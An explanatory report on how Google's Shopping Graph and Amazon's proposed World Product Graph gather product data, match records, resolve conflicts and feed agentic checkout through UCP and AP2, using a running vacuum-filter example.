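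On a page without structured data markup, Google's software has to work out the facts from the text. If the page shows $29 crossed out beside $24, a person can see that the price is $24, but a crawler may pick $29.

Manufacturers can send names, descriptions, pictures and features through Manufacturer Center, a separate Google service for brand owners. They benefit because shoppers can see the official description beside offers from many shops. This data needs updating less often because details such as a vacuum's weight do not change from hour to hour. However, an error in the data can spread to every shop's listing.

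Google gets reviews from shops, review services and shoppers. A shop that supplies reviews can get star ratings beside its products. Reviews go out of date more slowly than prices, but some are fake, and a rating that combines several variants of a product can hide a fault in one of them.

Google does not publish how much of the data comes from each channel. In its 2021 post, Google called the data it receives directly from brands and retailers the most important. Retail TouchPoints reported that all 50 billion listings, Google's published total at the time, were in Merchant Center. If that is accurate, Google's crawling mostly checks and enriches what merchants submit and adds few listings. But that wording comes from the interviewer's introduction, so it may be imprecise.

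### What Amazon's own sellers supply

Amazon's catalogue data comes mainly from vendors, who sell goods wholesale to Amazon, and marketplace sellers, who sell directly to shoppers on its site. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) said independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales in Amazon's store. Vendors and sellers both enter titles, descriptions, pictures, product codes and attributes specific to the type of product. A seller whose product is already in the catalogue normally adds only an offer with a price, condition and quantity.

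Sellers supply this data because they cannot sell on Amazon without it. Price and stock are usually current, since Amazon takes the orders itself and holds many of the goods in its own warehouses. Descriptions are less reliable because sellers benefit from any words that bring up their product in a search, accurate or not, and have little reason to fill in fields that do not help the sale.

In September 2026 Amazon announced that sellers would be able to run their Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok businesses from its dashboard (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales*). Morton (2026, *Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart*) points out that this gives Amazon more data from outside its own store. For example, a seller who used the dashboard to update the F20's price everywhere would reveal to Amazon what the filter costs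 at Walmart. Whether Amazon could put that price in a product graph would depend on its agreement with the seller.

### Shop Direct and Buy for Me

Shop Direct lists other shops' products in Amazon's search results, with links to the shops' own sites. Some listings have a Buy for Me button that lets Amazon's software place the order on the shop's site. In March 2026 Amazon said the programme included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. In the same announcement it opened Shop Direct to merchants' product feeds, so most of the data must have arrived some other way.

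Much of the product data came from shops' websites. According to Amazon's merchant FAQ, quoted by Modern Retail, all descriptions, images, prices and ratings came from merchants' sites. Amazon refreshed them "regularly" and reserved the right to modify them for display. TechRound, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon described the prices and product details as public information. PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third party feeds* calls the collection programme Project Starfish and describes AI agents that scraped independent brands' sites to create listings without the brands' consent.

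Amazon included brands in Buy for Me until they asked to leave. When it began testing the service in 2025, it wrote that brands "have the choice if they want to participate", which a brand could easily have taken to mean that Amazon would ask first.

Angie Chua, founder of the Californian stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, had always avoided selling on Amazon. She learned of the programme in late December 2025 from a run of unusual orders, many for products that she had discontinued or that were out of stock. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a photograph of trousers, which she has never sold. Amazon told Modern Retail that it does not generate AI images of brands' products, and the origin of the picture remains unclear.

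Other merchants objected that product data they had tried to control had spread to Amazon. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, yet she was able to buy a product from it through Buy for Me. Amanda Stewart found the 4,000 products of her children's clothing business, Mochi Kids, on Amazon. A brand she stocks, which forbids sales on Amazon, then contacted her, and she had to explain that she had not listed the goods there.

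Merchants also disagreed about whether the extra sales were worth having. In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, said she did not worry at first because "we were getting customers", but then people began to complain. An artist named Montes-Tarazas told the television station WRTV that he gets the money from each sale, but the buyers never see his website or get to join his mailing list.

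It is hard to tell how common these problems were. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent, a tiny fraction of 400,000 merchants. But only people who had heard of the survey could answer it, and others may not have known that Amazon was listing their goods. Amazon says it has had positive feedback. EcomCrew's *Amazon's "Buy for Me" Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* reports Amazon's claim that it checks prices and stock for Buy for Me listings, but any such checks did not prevent the orders that Chua had to cancel.

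To opt out, a merchant emails Amazon's "branddirect" address, and Amazon says it removes merchants promptly. Chua opted out but later found incomplete listings still on the site, with jumbled titles made from her original keywords. She worried they could draw searches away from her own shop. Merchants also have to notice the listings before they can opt out, and Stewart noticed hers only after watching Chua's video.

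Since March 2026, merchants have also been able to opt in using the feeds they already send to other partners through Feedonomics, Salsify or CEDCommerce, companies that distribute product data. Amazon says these feeds update the catalogue, prices and stock in real time, which should prevent most orders for discontinued goods. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) describes a free portal, added later in the year, where merchants verify their websites, connect their catalogues and can see which products are live. Merchants can leave at any time. So far, only customers in the United States can see the goods.

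The feeds give the programme a formal basis of consent, as PPC Land says, but only from the merchants who use them. In its March announcement, Amazon did not promise to stop copying data from shops that have not signed up, and it still directed merchants to opt-out instructions.

*Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) reports that merchants who join Shop Direct grant Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and reproduce their catalogue data and to create derivative works from it. This is a second-hand account on a cryptocurrency news site, so the actual terms may be narrower. If the account is accurate, Amazon could probably add the feeds to the World Product Graph without asking the merchants again.

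### What the World Product Graph would add

Some brands and retailers would send data to the World Product Graph continuously, according to Reuters' account in The Jerusalem Post. The document names Coca-Cola and Bayer as contributors and refers to a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" for the trial with the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. If the chief executives were involved, both companies probably took the idea seriously, but the phrase does not show that the trial went ahead or that Procter & Gamble agreed to anything beyond it.

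Continuous data would be most useful for details that change while the product's name stays the same, such as ingredients, allergens and pack sizes. A brand would have a good reason to send them, because a shopping assistant could then answer from the brand's own record instead of a reseller's old description.

The three named companies all make goods that are already sold on Amazon, so their data would improve existing records but add few new products. To add the products it lacks, Amazon would need data from makers that stay off its site, and companies such as Bobo Design Studio seem unlikely to volunteer it.

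Amazon's planned crawling of other retailers' sites could fill some of that gap. According to the document, the graph depends on how brands organise products on their own websites, which suggests that Amazon wants the links between products as well as their attributes. If the V200's maker lists the F20 under "replacement filters" on the vacuum's page, a crawler could record a "fits" link between the two. But it would record a false link if the maker used that section to advertise a filter for its newest model.

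It is still unknown how the crawling would work or whether Amazon would always ask permission. With Shop Direct, Amazon copied data first and removed it on request, but it might handle the World Product Graph differently after the complaints of early 2026.

### Whether Amazon would need permission

A shop can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from its pages, but the file cannot enforce the request. Under the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309 (2022), its rules are not a form of access authorisation. According to Modern Retail, Shopify has added a default "Robots & Agent policy" to its merchants' sites to deter unauthorised scraping, yet Shopify merchants are among the brands that reported unwanted listings in Chua's survey. Amazon may have copied their data before Shopify added the policy, so the listings do not prove that Amazon ignored it.

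Terms of use can be binding, but a court first has to find that the visitor accepted them. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) treat anyone who uses its services as having agreed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that Amazon's terms prohibit automated data collection, including of product listings, descriptions or prices. Other shops could adopt similar terms against Amazon. It would be awkward for Amazon to ignore them while relying on its own, but not in itself unlawful.

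US courts have often refused to enforce a website's terms against visitors who had no clear notice of them. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. Anyone whose crawler got past the password on Gorin's wholesale pages would be in a much weaker legal position, because US computer-misuse law covers unauthorised access.

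Amazon may not be free to republish everything on a page it is allowed to read. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that copyright does not protect facts, however much work went into gathering them. Amazon could therefore copy the F20's weight, GTIN and price without infringing copyright. But copyright usually does protect product photographs, such as the one of the filter, and it may belong to the shop, the maker or the photographer.

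Search engines have some freedom to use pictures. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), a case that also involved Google, a US appeals court found that Google's small preview images were probably fair use because they helped people find things, a different purpose from that of the originals. That argument is harder to make for a full-size photograph on an Amazon product page, because the photograph helps to sell the filter there just as it did on the shop's page.

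Copyright protects some written descriptions more than others. A bare specification such as "washable foam, 12 cm" has little or no protection, but an original paragraph about the filter normally does. Amazon could still infringe copyright if it edited that paragraph before displaying it, because copyright also covers adaptations. It could avoid most of the risk by extracting the facts and writing its own descriptions. It could also get permission from brands to use their pictures and text, which makes the contributions from Coca-Cola and Bayer more valuable than the facts alone.

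In the European Union, a separate database right can protect a collection of facts if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. Copying a large part of a retailer's catalogue could infringe that right even if no single entry is protected by copyright. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent on creating data does not count as investment in obtaining it. A shop that sets its own prices is creating data, so it may have a weaker claim over its price list than a comparison site that collected prices from hundreds of shops.

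### Whether rivals would supply each other

A large retailer such as Walmart has little obvious reason to send Amazon its data. It already has plenty of customers, and its live prices and stock levels would help Amazon undercut it. Retailers risk less by supplying Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and sells few competing goods.

Amazon might not need its largest rivals to cooperate, because manufacturers can supply records of many of the same goods. It would mainly lack data on Walmart's prices, stock levels and own-brand goods, which it could try to collect by crawling the web.

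Smaller shops have better reasons to take part. Shop Direct gives them access to Amazon's customers without a participation fee and lets them keep control of prices, delivery and customer service. Shops that expect Amazon to copy their websites anyway may also prefer to send a correct feed. They would be doing so reluctantly, and would lose this reason if they found an effective way to block Amazon's crawler.

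Amazon also chooses how much product data to share with Google, and it may have shared less in 2025. That July, agencies that track Google's ad auctions reported that Amazon had suddenly stopped buying Shopping ads in all its markets. About a month later, they saw the ads return in other countries but not in the United States. Google builds Shopping ads from data that advertisers submit, so Amazon must have supplied it with product data while buying the ads. Stopping the ads does not prove that Amazon withdrew the data, and these reports are too old to show what it submits in late 2026.

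Modern Retail reports that Amazon also took several steps in 2025 to block other companies' crawlers, including some of Google's. Amazon's product pages still appeared in ordinary Google search results that year, so the measures cannot have covered every Google crawler. Neither company publishes how many of Amazon's listings are in the Shopping Graph.

Without Amazon's listings, Google would mainly lack Amazon's prices. Someone who asked Google for the cheapest V200 might get an answer based on shops A and B and not learn that Amazon had it for less.

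## How records from many sources become one product

Merchants, brands and crawlers supply records that describe the same goods in different words, units and codes. To show one product with several offers, a product graph's software has to work out which records match and which conflicting facts to keep. Neither Google nor Amazon has published the full pipeline it uses today. The steps below come from research papers, some by Amazon employees, and either company may combine them or run them in another order.

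### Three records of one filter

Suppose a graph receives these three records, all for the F20 filter, which fits the V200 vacuum. Shop C left out the GTIN. Shop D named the wrong vacuum, the V100, an older machine that takes the F10 filter.

| Field | Shop A | Shop C | Shop D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | F20 filter | F20 washable filter | F-20 foam filter |
| GTIN | 012345678905 | missing | 0012345678905 |
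| Width | 12 cm | 120 mm | 4.7 in |
| Fits | V200 | V200 | V100 |
| Price | $24 | $15 | $19 |

The software first normalises the fields, rewriting them in a common form. It can pad both GTINs to 14 digits with leading zeros, which makes them identical. It can also drop the hyphen from "F-20" and convert every width to millimetres. Shop D's 4.7 inches comes to 119.4 mm, so the software has to tolerate small rounding differences. If it tolerates too much, an F10 that is 122 mm wide will seem the same size as an F20.

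Fixed rules work well for standardizing units but not product nicknames. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) gives the example of a Samsung phone that one shop calls a "Sammy Galaxy" and another lists under a model number. A language model can rewrite both as the phone's standard name.

Rewriting product records with a language model before matching them helps only some of the time. Karapiperis and colleagues had GPT-5 turn records into short standard names before an ordinary word search looked for matches. On a dataset of Amazon and Google records, the search found 93% of the true matches, up from 79%. On another dataset, Abt-Buy, the figure fell from 91% to 76%, presumably because the rewriting removed or changed words that matching records had shared. If the model invents a detail, the mistake also stays in the index and can spoil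 every later search.

### Narrowing the candidates

A set of *n* records contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 60 billion listings in Google's Shopping Graph therefore form about 1.8 × 10²¹ pairs. A system that made a billion comparisons a second would need about 57,000 years to compare them all.

Almost all of those comparisons would be unnecessary, such as checking a vacuum filter against a lipstick. If the software first sorts the listings into groups of 100 similar ones and compares only within each group, there are 600 million groups with 4,950 pairs in each. The same system could finish those roughly 3 × 10¹² comparisons in 50 minutes. The group size is an illustration, and real groups would vary in size and overlap.

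Researchers call this narrowing step "blocking". One method is a word search that ranks records by the terms they share. It can distinguish "128GB" from "256GB", but it may not match "PS5" with "PlayStation 5". Another method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and looks for records whose numbers are close together. Embeddings match the two names for the PlayStation 5, but they also place the PlayStation 4 close to it.

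Combining the two methods helps a little. On a dataset of Amazon and Walmart records, Karapiperis and colleagues found 86% of the true matches with the word search, 88% with embeddings and 89% with the combination. Later steps examine only the pairs found in this one, so they cannot recover the remaining 11%. Shop C's filter would probably be found, since its title contains "F20". If shop C had called it "washable foam filter, part 9981", a word search might have ranked hundreds of other filters above it.

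The software can group records that share a GTIN by that number alone, without the search. Once a graph exists, the software doesn't have to repeat the whole job every day. It only needs to compare each new listing with its candidates.

### Deciding which records match

Precision and recall measure how well product matching works. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the software finds. The three filter records form three true pairs: A with C, A with D, and C with D. If the software declares only two matches, A with D and A with some shop's F10, its precision is one half and its recall is one third.

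The records from shops A and D are easy to match because their GTINs agree, although sellers sometimes copy the wrong code. Shop C's record has to be matched by its title, width and description. A language model can weigh this evidence. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes prompts that make a model list the evidence for and against a match before it decides. One of its examples pairs a Panasonic camera with a Panasonic phone, which have little in common besides the brand. For shops C and D, the part number and width favour a match, while the different vacuums count against it.

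Karapiperis and colleagues tested the whole process from finding candidates to deciding matches on six datasets. One of them, Abt-Buy, has about 1,100 records from each of two sources. Gemma, a small open model from Google, checked five candidates for each record. Its best result was a precision of 83% and a recall of 91% (an F1 score of 0.87), and it took about 22 minutes.

The largest dataset pairs 100,000 records with 2 million. The researchers did not use language models on it because of the cost, and their best method had a recall of 70% but a precision of only 11%. Many of the products differed only in version number or capacity. Precision also suffered because the software retrieved ten candidates for every record, even if it had only one or two true matches. These results come from small models without special training, running on one modest server, so Google and Amazon can surely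 do better. But they still show how much harder matching becomes when a catalogue is full of near-identical products.

On Abt-Buy, Gemma checked about four pairs a second. At that speed, the 3 trillion pairs from the example above would take more than 20,000 years. Thousands of faster chips would greatly shorten this, but a company would probably still use software that needs less computing for most pairs and reserve its language models for doubtful ones like shop C's.

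Software can match products correctly only after someone has decided what counts as the same product. The Abt-Buy dataset has 1,097 true matches, more than the number of records in its smaller catalogue, because one shop may use a single code for an item while the other has a code for each colour. A graph that treats each colour as a separate product, as Google's foundation example suggests its graph does, would need to reject some of those matches.

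### What a small error rate does to billions of listings

If the 60 billion listings describe 12 billion products, with five listings each, there are 120 billion true matches, because five listings of one product form ten pairs. The software compares 2.97 trillion pairs within the groups of 100. If those pairs include all the true matches, the other 2.85 trillion are not matches. The table shows what happens if the software finds 95% of the true matches but also accepts some of the wrong pairs.

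| Wrong pairs accepted | False matches | True matches found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 285 million | 114 billion | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2.85 billion | 114 billion | 97.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 28.5 billion | 114 billion | 80% | 95% |

Software that rejects 99% of wrong pairs would still get one in five of its matches wrong, because wrong pairs outnumber true ones by about 24 to 1. Some of the 6 billion missed matches would do no harm, because other matches can join the same listings. If the software misses the match between the listings from shops A and C but matches both to shop D's listing, all three still end up under one product.

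False matches spread in the same way. Suppose shop E sells the F10 for $12. The software matches shop E's record to shop D's because both mention the V100, and it has already matched shop D's to shop A's by GTIN. It therefore merges the F10 with the F20. When the V200's owner asks an assistant for the cheapest filter that fits, the assistant finds shop E's offer under the F20 and recommends it, even though the filter is 2 mm too wide. The software would also combine the two filters' reviews, so complaints about one could lower the other's rating.

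If the software instead leaves shop C's record unmerged because it lacks a GTIN, the lowest price shown for the F20 is $19. The owner buys from shop D, pays $4 more than necessary and never finds out. Shop C may not know it lost a sale.

A company can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence it requires to merge records. For example, it could refuse to merge any record without a GTIN unless the part number, width and compatible model all agree. That rule would exclude more wrong filters but also hide more cheap ones. The stricter rule seems better for software that places orders by itself, since a wrong part is usually worse than a slightly higher price. Neither company has published the thresholds it uses.

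### Extracting attributes

Shop C's title contains the word "washable", but its record may have no field for that property. Attribute extraction turns such text into values that software can filter and compare.

*Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent public account of how Amazon does this. A large language model first chooses up to 20 attributes that matter to buyers in each product category, such as pump pressure and tank capacity for coffee makers. A much smaller model then reads each product's text and fills in the values. It fills them in all at once, which is about nine times faster than doing so one after another. Instructions on units and permitted values keep it from recording "30 oz" for one product and "thirty ounces" for the next.

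The small model gave the right answer about 85% of the time on a sample of 20,000 products, as often as the large model that had supplied its training examples. That figure includes 33 percentage points for values it correctly left blank because the text did not give them. It missed a value in 3.5% of cases and gave a wrong one in about 2%. Another 4.6% of its answers had no direct support in the text, though roughly half of these seemed to be reasonable inferences, such as "plastic" from "BPA-free".

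*Beyond Exact Match* (2026) presents evidence that scores like these depend more on the marking method than on the choice of model, because strict marking rejects valid answers that differ only in wording. Vedula and colleagues used a language model as their judge, but human assessors also rated 85% of values correct on 500 products, so the figure is probably sound.

The small model processed 30 million products in about 36 hours for $5,000, compared with $63,000 for the large one. At the small model's rate, one pass over 60 billion records would cost around $10 million, which Google or Amazon could easily afford. Accuracy is the harder problem, because with 20 attributes for each of 300 million products, an error rate of 2% would mean 120 million wrong values.

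Amazon has run this system on hundreds of millions of products in two marketplaces and stores the results in an internal knowledge base. The system processes only text, so if a photograph of two filters is the only sign that shop C's $15 price is for a pair, the system will miss it. Some newer models process images and text together, and *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) lists attribute extraction among their uses in online retail.

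Amazon was already working on this problem by 2020, when *AutoKnow* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2020) asked whether anyone could build a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, for all products in the world. The system it described, much of which Amazon had put into use, had collected over a billion facts about more than 11,000 types of product. It filled in missing values from titles and descriptions, removed implausible ones and identified "choc." and "chocolate" as the same flavour. On average, it improved the precision of Amazon's structured data by 7.6% and the recall by 16.4%. These figures are for attribute values, not matches between records.

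A year later, in the abstract for the keynote *Zero to One Billion*, Dong (2021) described Amazon's Product Graph as "an authoritative knowledge graph for all products in the world", so the ambition behind the World Product Graph is at least five years old. But AutoKnow worked from Amazon's own catalogue and its customers' searches, purchases and reviews. It did not have to decide whether a record from another shop described a product Amazon already listed. The World Product Graph would have to do this for a large part of its data.

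Google researchers have also studied attribute extraction. In 2022 they released MAVE, a dataset built from Amazon product pages for training and testing extraction software, but it doesn't show what the Shopping Graph uses. Google says briefly that the Shopping Graph draws on images, descriptions, reviews and YouTube videos from across the web, and uses machine learning to infer less obvious qualities, such as how well a coat packs or performs in the cold.

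### Resolving conflicts

Once the three filter records are combined, their prices do not conflict, because each price belongs to one shop's listing. But which vacuum the filter fits is a fact about the product, so the graph needs a single value, and the shops have supplied two.

The simplest solution is a vote, which the V200 wins by two to one. But shops copy from each other, and if ten resellers had taken their descriptions from shop D, the V100 would win by eleven to two. A better method gives more weight to sources that have been right before, or to the manufacturer. Manufacturers also make mistakes, though, and some no longer have a website.

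Amazon's catalogue unit must process hundreds of millions of updates, according to Amazon's *Powering online shopping for global customers*, so people cannot settle many of these cases by hand. Arici describes one of the company's solutions in *How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale*. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, several small models process each routine case, and a stronger model investigates when they disagree. It stores its findings as guidance for later cases, and the error rate fell as this guidance accumulated.

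The method saves computation because the large model works only on disputed cases, but the small models can agree and still be wrong. Shop D's record wrongly lists the filter as fitting the V100, and all of the small models could accept that after reading it. They would need the other shops' records or the manufacturer's page to find the mistake. The ZenML summary covers models that disagree about a catalogue entry, and Amazon may well handle disagreements between outside sources differently.

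### Adding product relationships

The last step connects products to each other. Amazon's catalogue system extracts compatibility, among other attributes, from new listings, according to a copy of the Amazon post hosted by HKU SPACE, an education provider in Hong Kong. To turn a compatibility field containing the text "V200" into a link, the software still has to find the right vacuum in the graph and avoid, say, a V200 Plus that takes a different filter. Adding a relationship therefore requires another round of product matching, which can introduce more errors.

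A wrong relationship also affects more than one offer. If the software accepted shop D's claim, the graph would list the F20 as fitting the V100, and V100 owners would see all three shops' offers.

Customers' purchases also reveal relationships between products, since people who buy a vacuum often buy its filter too. But someone might buy a V200 vacuum with an F10 filter because they still have a V100 at home. In *COSMO* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues tried to find the reasons behind Amazon purchases by having language models explain them. They used 3.1 million pairs of products that customers had bought together and 1.9 million pairs of a search and the purchase that followed.

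Human reviewers judged 15,000 of the explanations for joint purchases and found only 14.5% plausible, compared with 44.3% for purchases after a search. The models had usually explained only one of the two products. Yu and colleagues then trained software on these judgements to filter the rest. The resulting graph had 6.3 million records and 29 million links of 15 types. The models that wrote the explanations date from 2022, and current ones would very likely do better.

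COSMO's links mostly describe what people want from a product. Its "used with" link connects a product to a general description such as "surface cover", not to a particular model. AutoKnow's graph linked each product only to its attributes, not to other products. Neither system could have established that the F20 fits the V200. Amazon may have better unpublished relationship data, but the systems in these two papers have the same gap that the World Product Graph document identifies as a problem.

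### Listings at Google, relationships at Amazon

Google usually describes the Shopping Graph in terms of listings, with their prices, stock and reviews. The passages of the Amazon document in the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post focus on "product relationships" and how brands organise products on their own websites. This difference in emphasis may not mean that Google has built a database of offers while Amazon wants a database of connections.

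The difference probably lies more in how the companies describe their graphs than in how they designed them. Google's 2021 description of the Shopping Graph already included relationships. Google also suggests handbags and boots to go with a coat, and since January 2026 it has been introducing merchant fields for compatible accessories and substitutes. These fields are for much stricter connections, such as a filter that fits a vacuum. Amazon already has prices, stock and reviews for everything in its store, so there was little reason to discuss them at length in a proposal for a new project.

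Each company also emphasises what its business requires. Google sends shoppers to other companies' shops, so it needs current offers from as many shops as possible and has to match those offers to products. Amazon's sellers normally add their offers to existing records, so much of the matching is already done. Once Amazon added other retailers' goods, it would face the same matching problem as Google.

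Amazon's use of brands' websites could distinguish its graph from Google's if Amazon copied relationships between products from those sites instead of inferring them from purchases. But the document's wording could also refer to ordinary categories and colour variants, which any product graph needs. Google crawls the same websites and may already use them in this way.

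## How Google uses the Shopping Graph in search, AI Mode and Gemini

Google uses the Shopping Graph to show products in ordinary search results, AI Mode (the conversational form of Google Search) and its chatbot, the Gemini app. Since October 2026, US shoppers have also been able to collect goods from several shops in a cart run by Google and pay for them there. Other companies' agents can query shops that adopt the Universal Commerce Protocol, but Google does not appear to offer a public way to query the Shopping Graph itself.

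### From a request to a list of bags

Google's *Shop with AI Mode*, published in May 2025, gives the example of a shopper who wants a cute travel bag and then asks for one suited to a trip to Portland, Oregon, in May.

Google's language model, also called Gemini, interprets the request. According to Google, the model recognises that someone asking for a cute bag wants visual ideas, so AI Mode shows a panel of pictures and listings personalised to the shopper's tastes.

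Finding a bag for a spring trip to Portland, Oregon, takes more work because few shops label bags by destination and season. AI Mode runs several searches at once, which Google calls a query fan-out, to find out what makes a bag suitable for rainy weather and long journeys. These searches produce criteria such as waterproof material and easy-to-reach pockets. The Shopping Graph supplies bag listings with prices, reviews, colours and availability, so Google's software can leave out any bags that cost more than $100.

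The language model then arranges the answer to suit the question. Google says the answer may be pictures for people looking for ideas, or a comparison table for people choosing between a few products. The table can include points from reviews, such as how a moisturiser feels on the skin.

Google does not explain how AI Mode would choose between 300 bags that all met the criteria, or how it handles a bag whose record lacks information about waterproofing. Merchants can supply some missing details through "conversational attributes", which Google introduced as a separate type of product data in May 2026, according to PPC Land. MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Support Shorter AI Commerce Timelines* (2026) reports that Google announced more of these attributes on 16 September.

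### Where the Shopping Graph is in use

| Use | Launch | Countries by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 2021 | Many |
| Shopping in AI Mode | Announced May 2025, major upgrade November 2025 | At least the US, UK and Canada |
| Shopping in the Gemini app | November 2025 | US; Canada since March 2026 |
| Price tracking with agentic checkout | November 2025 | US, at selected shops |
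| Calls to nearby shops | November 2025 | US, for some categories |
| Checkout through UCP | Early 2026 | US; Canada since November 2026 |
| Universal Cart | October 2026 | US |

Google can phone local shops for information its database may lack. If a shopper searches for certain products "near me", Google can ask shops about stock and prices, then send the shopper the answers along with the local stock data it already has. It could in principle reach a hardware shop with no website this way, although the service began with toys, electronics, and health and beauty products.

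Agentic checkout starts on a product listing, where the shopper taps "track price", picks a size and colour and enters the most they want to pay. When the price falls to that limit or below, Google sends a notification and, at eligible shops, offers to buy the item. Once the shopper has confirmed the purchase and delivery details, Google's software adds the item to a cart on the shop's website and pays with Google Pay. The first shops included Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some that use Shopify.

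Universal Cart holds goods from different shops in one place. Google planned to launch it in the summer of 2026 but released it on 15 October, according to Google's announcement, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). The cart is available in Search and the Gemini app, and Google plans to add it to YouTube and Gmail. It checks for price drops and restocked goods, finds discount codes and suggests which of the shopper's cards to use.

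Within days, many US users had "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons in ordinary search results too. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes an offer for a $70 phone case. Google's panel applied the code FALL15, which took off $10.50, and showed a total of $59.50 before tax. The "Visit site" button was still the largest of the three, but the shopper no longer needed it. A shop cannot see what a shopper has saved in the cart until the shopper transfers the items to it.

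Google also promises that the cart will check compatibility. In Google's example, a shopper building a computer adds parts from several retailers, and the cart points out any that do not work together and suggests alternatives. Amazon's document says customers leave Amazon to research this kind of product relationship. Google has not published how the check works. It could use links stored in the Shopping Graph, or a language model could compare the parts' specifications when the shopper adds them. Computer parts are a fairly easy case because their makers state standard sockets and memory types, so the example does not show that the cart would catch an F10 filter bought for a V200 vacuum.

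Google has named Canada, Australia and the UK as the next countries for its checkout, but no EU country. In *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, Constantin (2026) links the EU's absence to an €890 million fine that the European Commission imposed in July 2026 under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Of that fine, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. The link is plausible because the cart keeps shoppers inside Google's results, but it is Constantin's interpretation, not Google's explanation.

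### The Universal Commerce Protocol, step by step

The first version of agentic checkout had to operate each shop's website. UCP replaces that with standard messages between an agent and a shop. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart and released it on 11 January 2026. If the V200's owner asked an agent for a washable filter under $20, a purchase from shop C could go like this:

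1. Shop C publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website. Google's *UCP profile* explains that this file states the protocol version, where to send requests and how the shop handles payment. It also contains public keys, which let Google verify that a message really came from the shop.
2. The agent reads the profile and compares it with its own. In Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, both sides declare the functions and payment methods they support, and the protocol works out which ones they can use together.
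3. The agent searches the shop's catalogue for a washable V200 filter with a maximum price of 2000, because UCP gives amounts in cents. The shop returns matching products with their variants, prices and availability. If Google has already found the filter in the Shopping Graph, it may not need this step.
4. The agent opens a checkout session and sends the chosen item and the delivery details. The shop returns the total, including delivery.
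5. The owner approves the purchase. Google passes encrypted payment details to the shop's existing payment processor, according to Numinix's *What Is UCP?*, a guide from a web development company.
6. The shop ships the filter and sends updates on the order back to Google.

Shop C remains the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale. Google Pay supplies the payment details, and the shop handles order confirmations and customer support. PPC Land points out that this differs from a marketplace in which Google would become the seller.

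Checkout also lets the shop correct an old price. If shop C's $15 filter now costs $22, the shop can return the new price in step 4, and the owner can see before paying that it is over budget. A shop can also lower the price at this point. In an example from Google, the luggage brand Monos offers a shopper a new-member price on a suitcase during the conversation.

Accounts differ on when this checkout first went live. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 11 January that the buy button would arrive "soon", but PPC Land reports that Target and Walmart turned it on that same day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Help Document On Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Checkout* (2026) dates Google's announcement of checkout in AI Mode to February. The checkout expanded to Canada on or shortly before 5 November, when *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson,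 2026) reported it. Google plans to connect the checkout to Merchant Center in Canada in 2027.

Shops can also have Universal Cart send shoppers to the shop's own site to pay. Southern (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, describes this as a one-way handoff.

### What AP2 adds

Payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent places the order while the shopper is away, there is no such click, and the bank cannot easily tell whether the shopper agreed. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the shopper has authorised.

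Say the V200's owner tells an agent to buy a washable filter as soon as one costs less than $20. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which covers the items and terms, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises payment from a particular card or account. The Agent Payments Protocol specification requires the agent to get both signed through a "trusted surface", which could be a secure screen on the owner's phone. According to Eco, a payments company, the Checkout Mandate goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate goes to the card networks and the firm that holds the owner's payment details. Each mandate has an open and a closed stage, presumably so the owner can sign the limits in advance and the agent can add the exact purchase later.

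The specification also requires ordinary program code, not a language model, to check the mandates. If a misleading product page led an agent to choose a $200 filter, the code would reject the purchase for exceeding the owner's $20 limit. However, the code can only enforce what the owner signed, so it would not stop the agent from buying a $12 F10 because of a wrong "fits" link.

AP2 matters most for purchases that nobody confirms at the time. In Rijo's account of the October launch, a person still starts each purchase by pressing a button. Google announced in May 2026 that it would bring the protocol to its own products in the following months, starting with Gemini Spark.

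### Whether outside agents can query the Shopping Graph

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives outside agents access to shops, not to Google's database. Its *Catalog Search Capability* page (2026) defines a search as covering "the business's product catalog". The related *Catalog Capability* page lists price comparison as a use, but this means comparing variants of a product at one shop.

An outside agent looking for the cheapest F20 would therefore have to know that shops A, C and D exist, query each one and match their records itself. Google has already done this work in the Shopping Graph.

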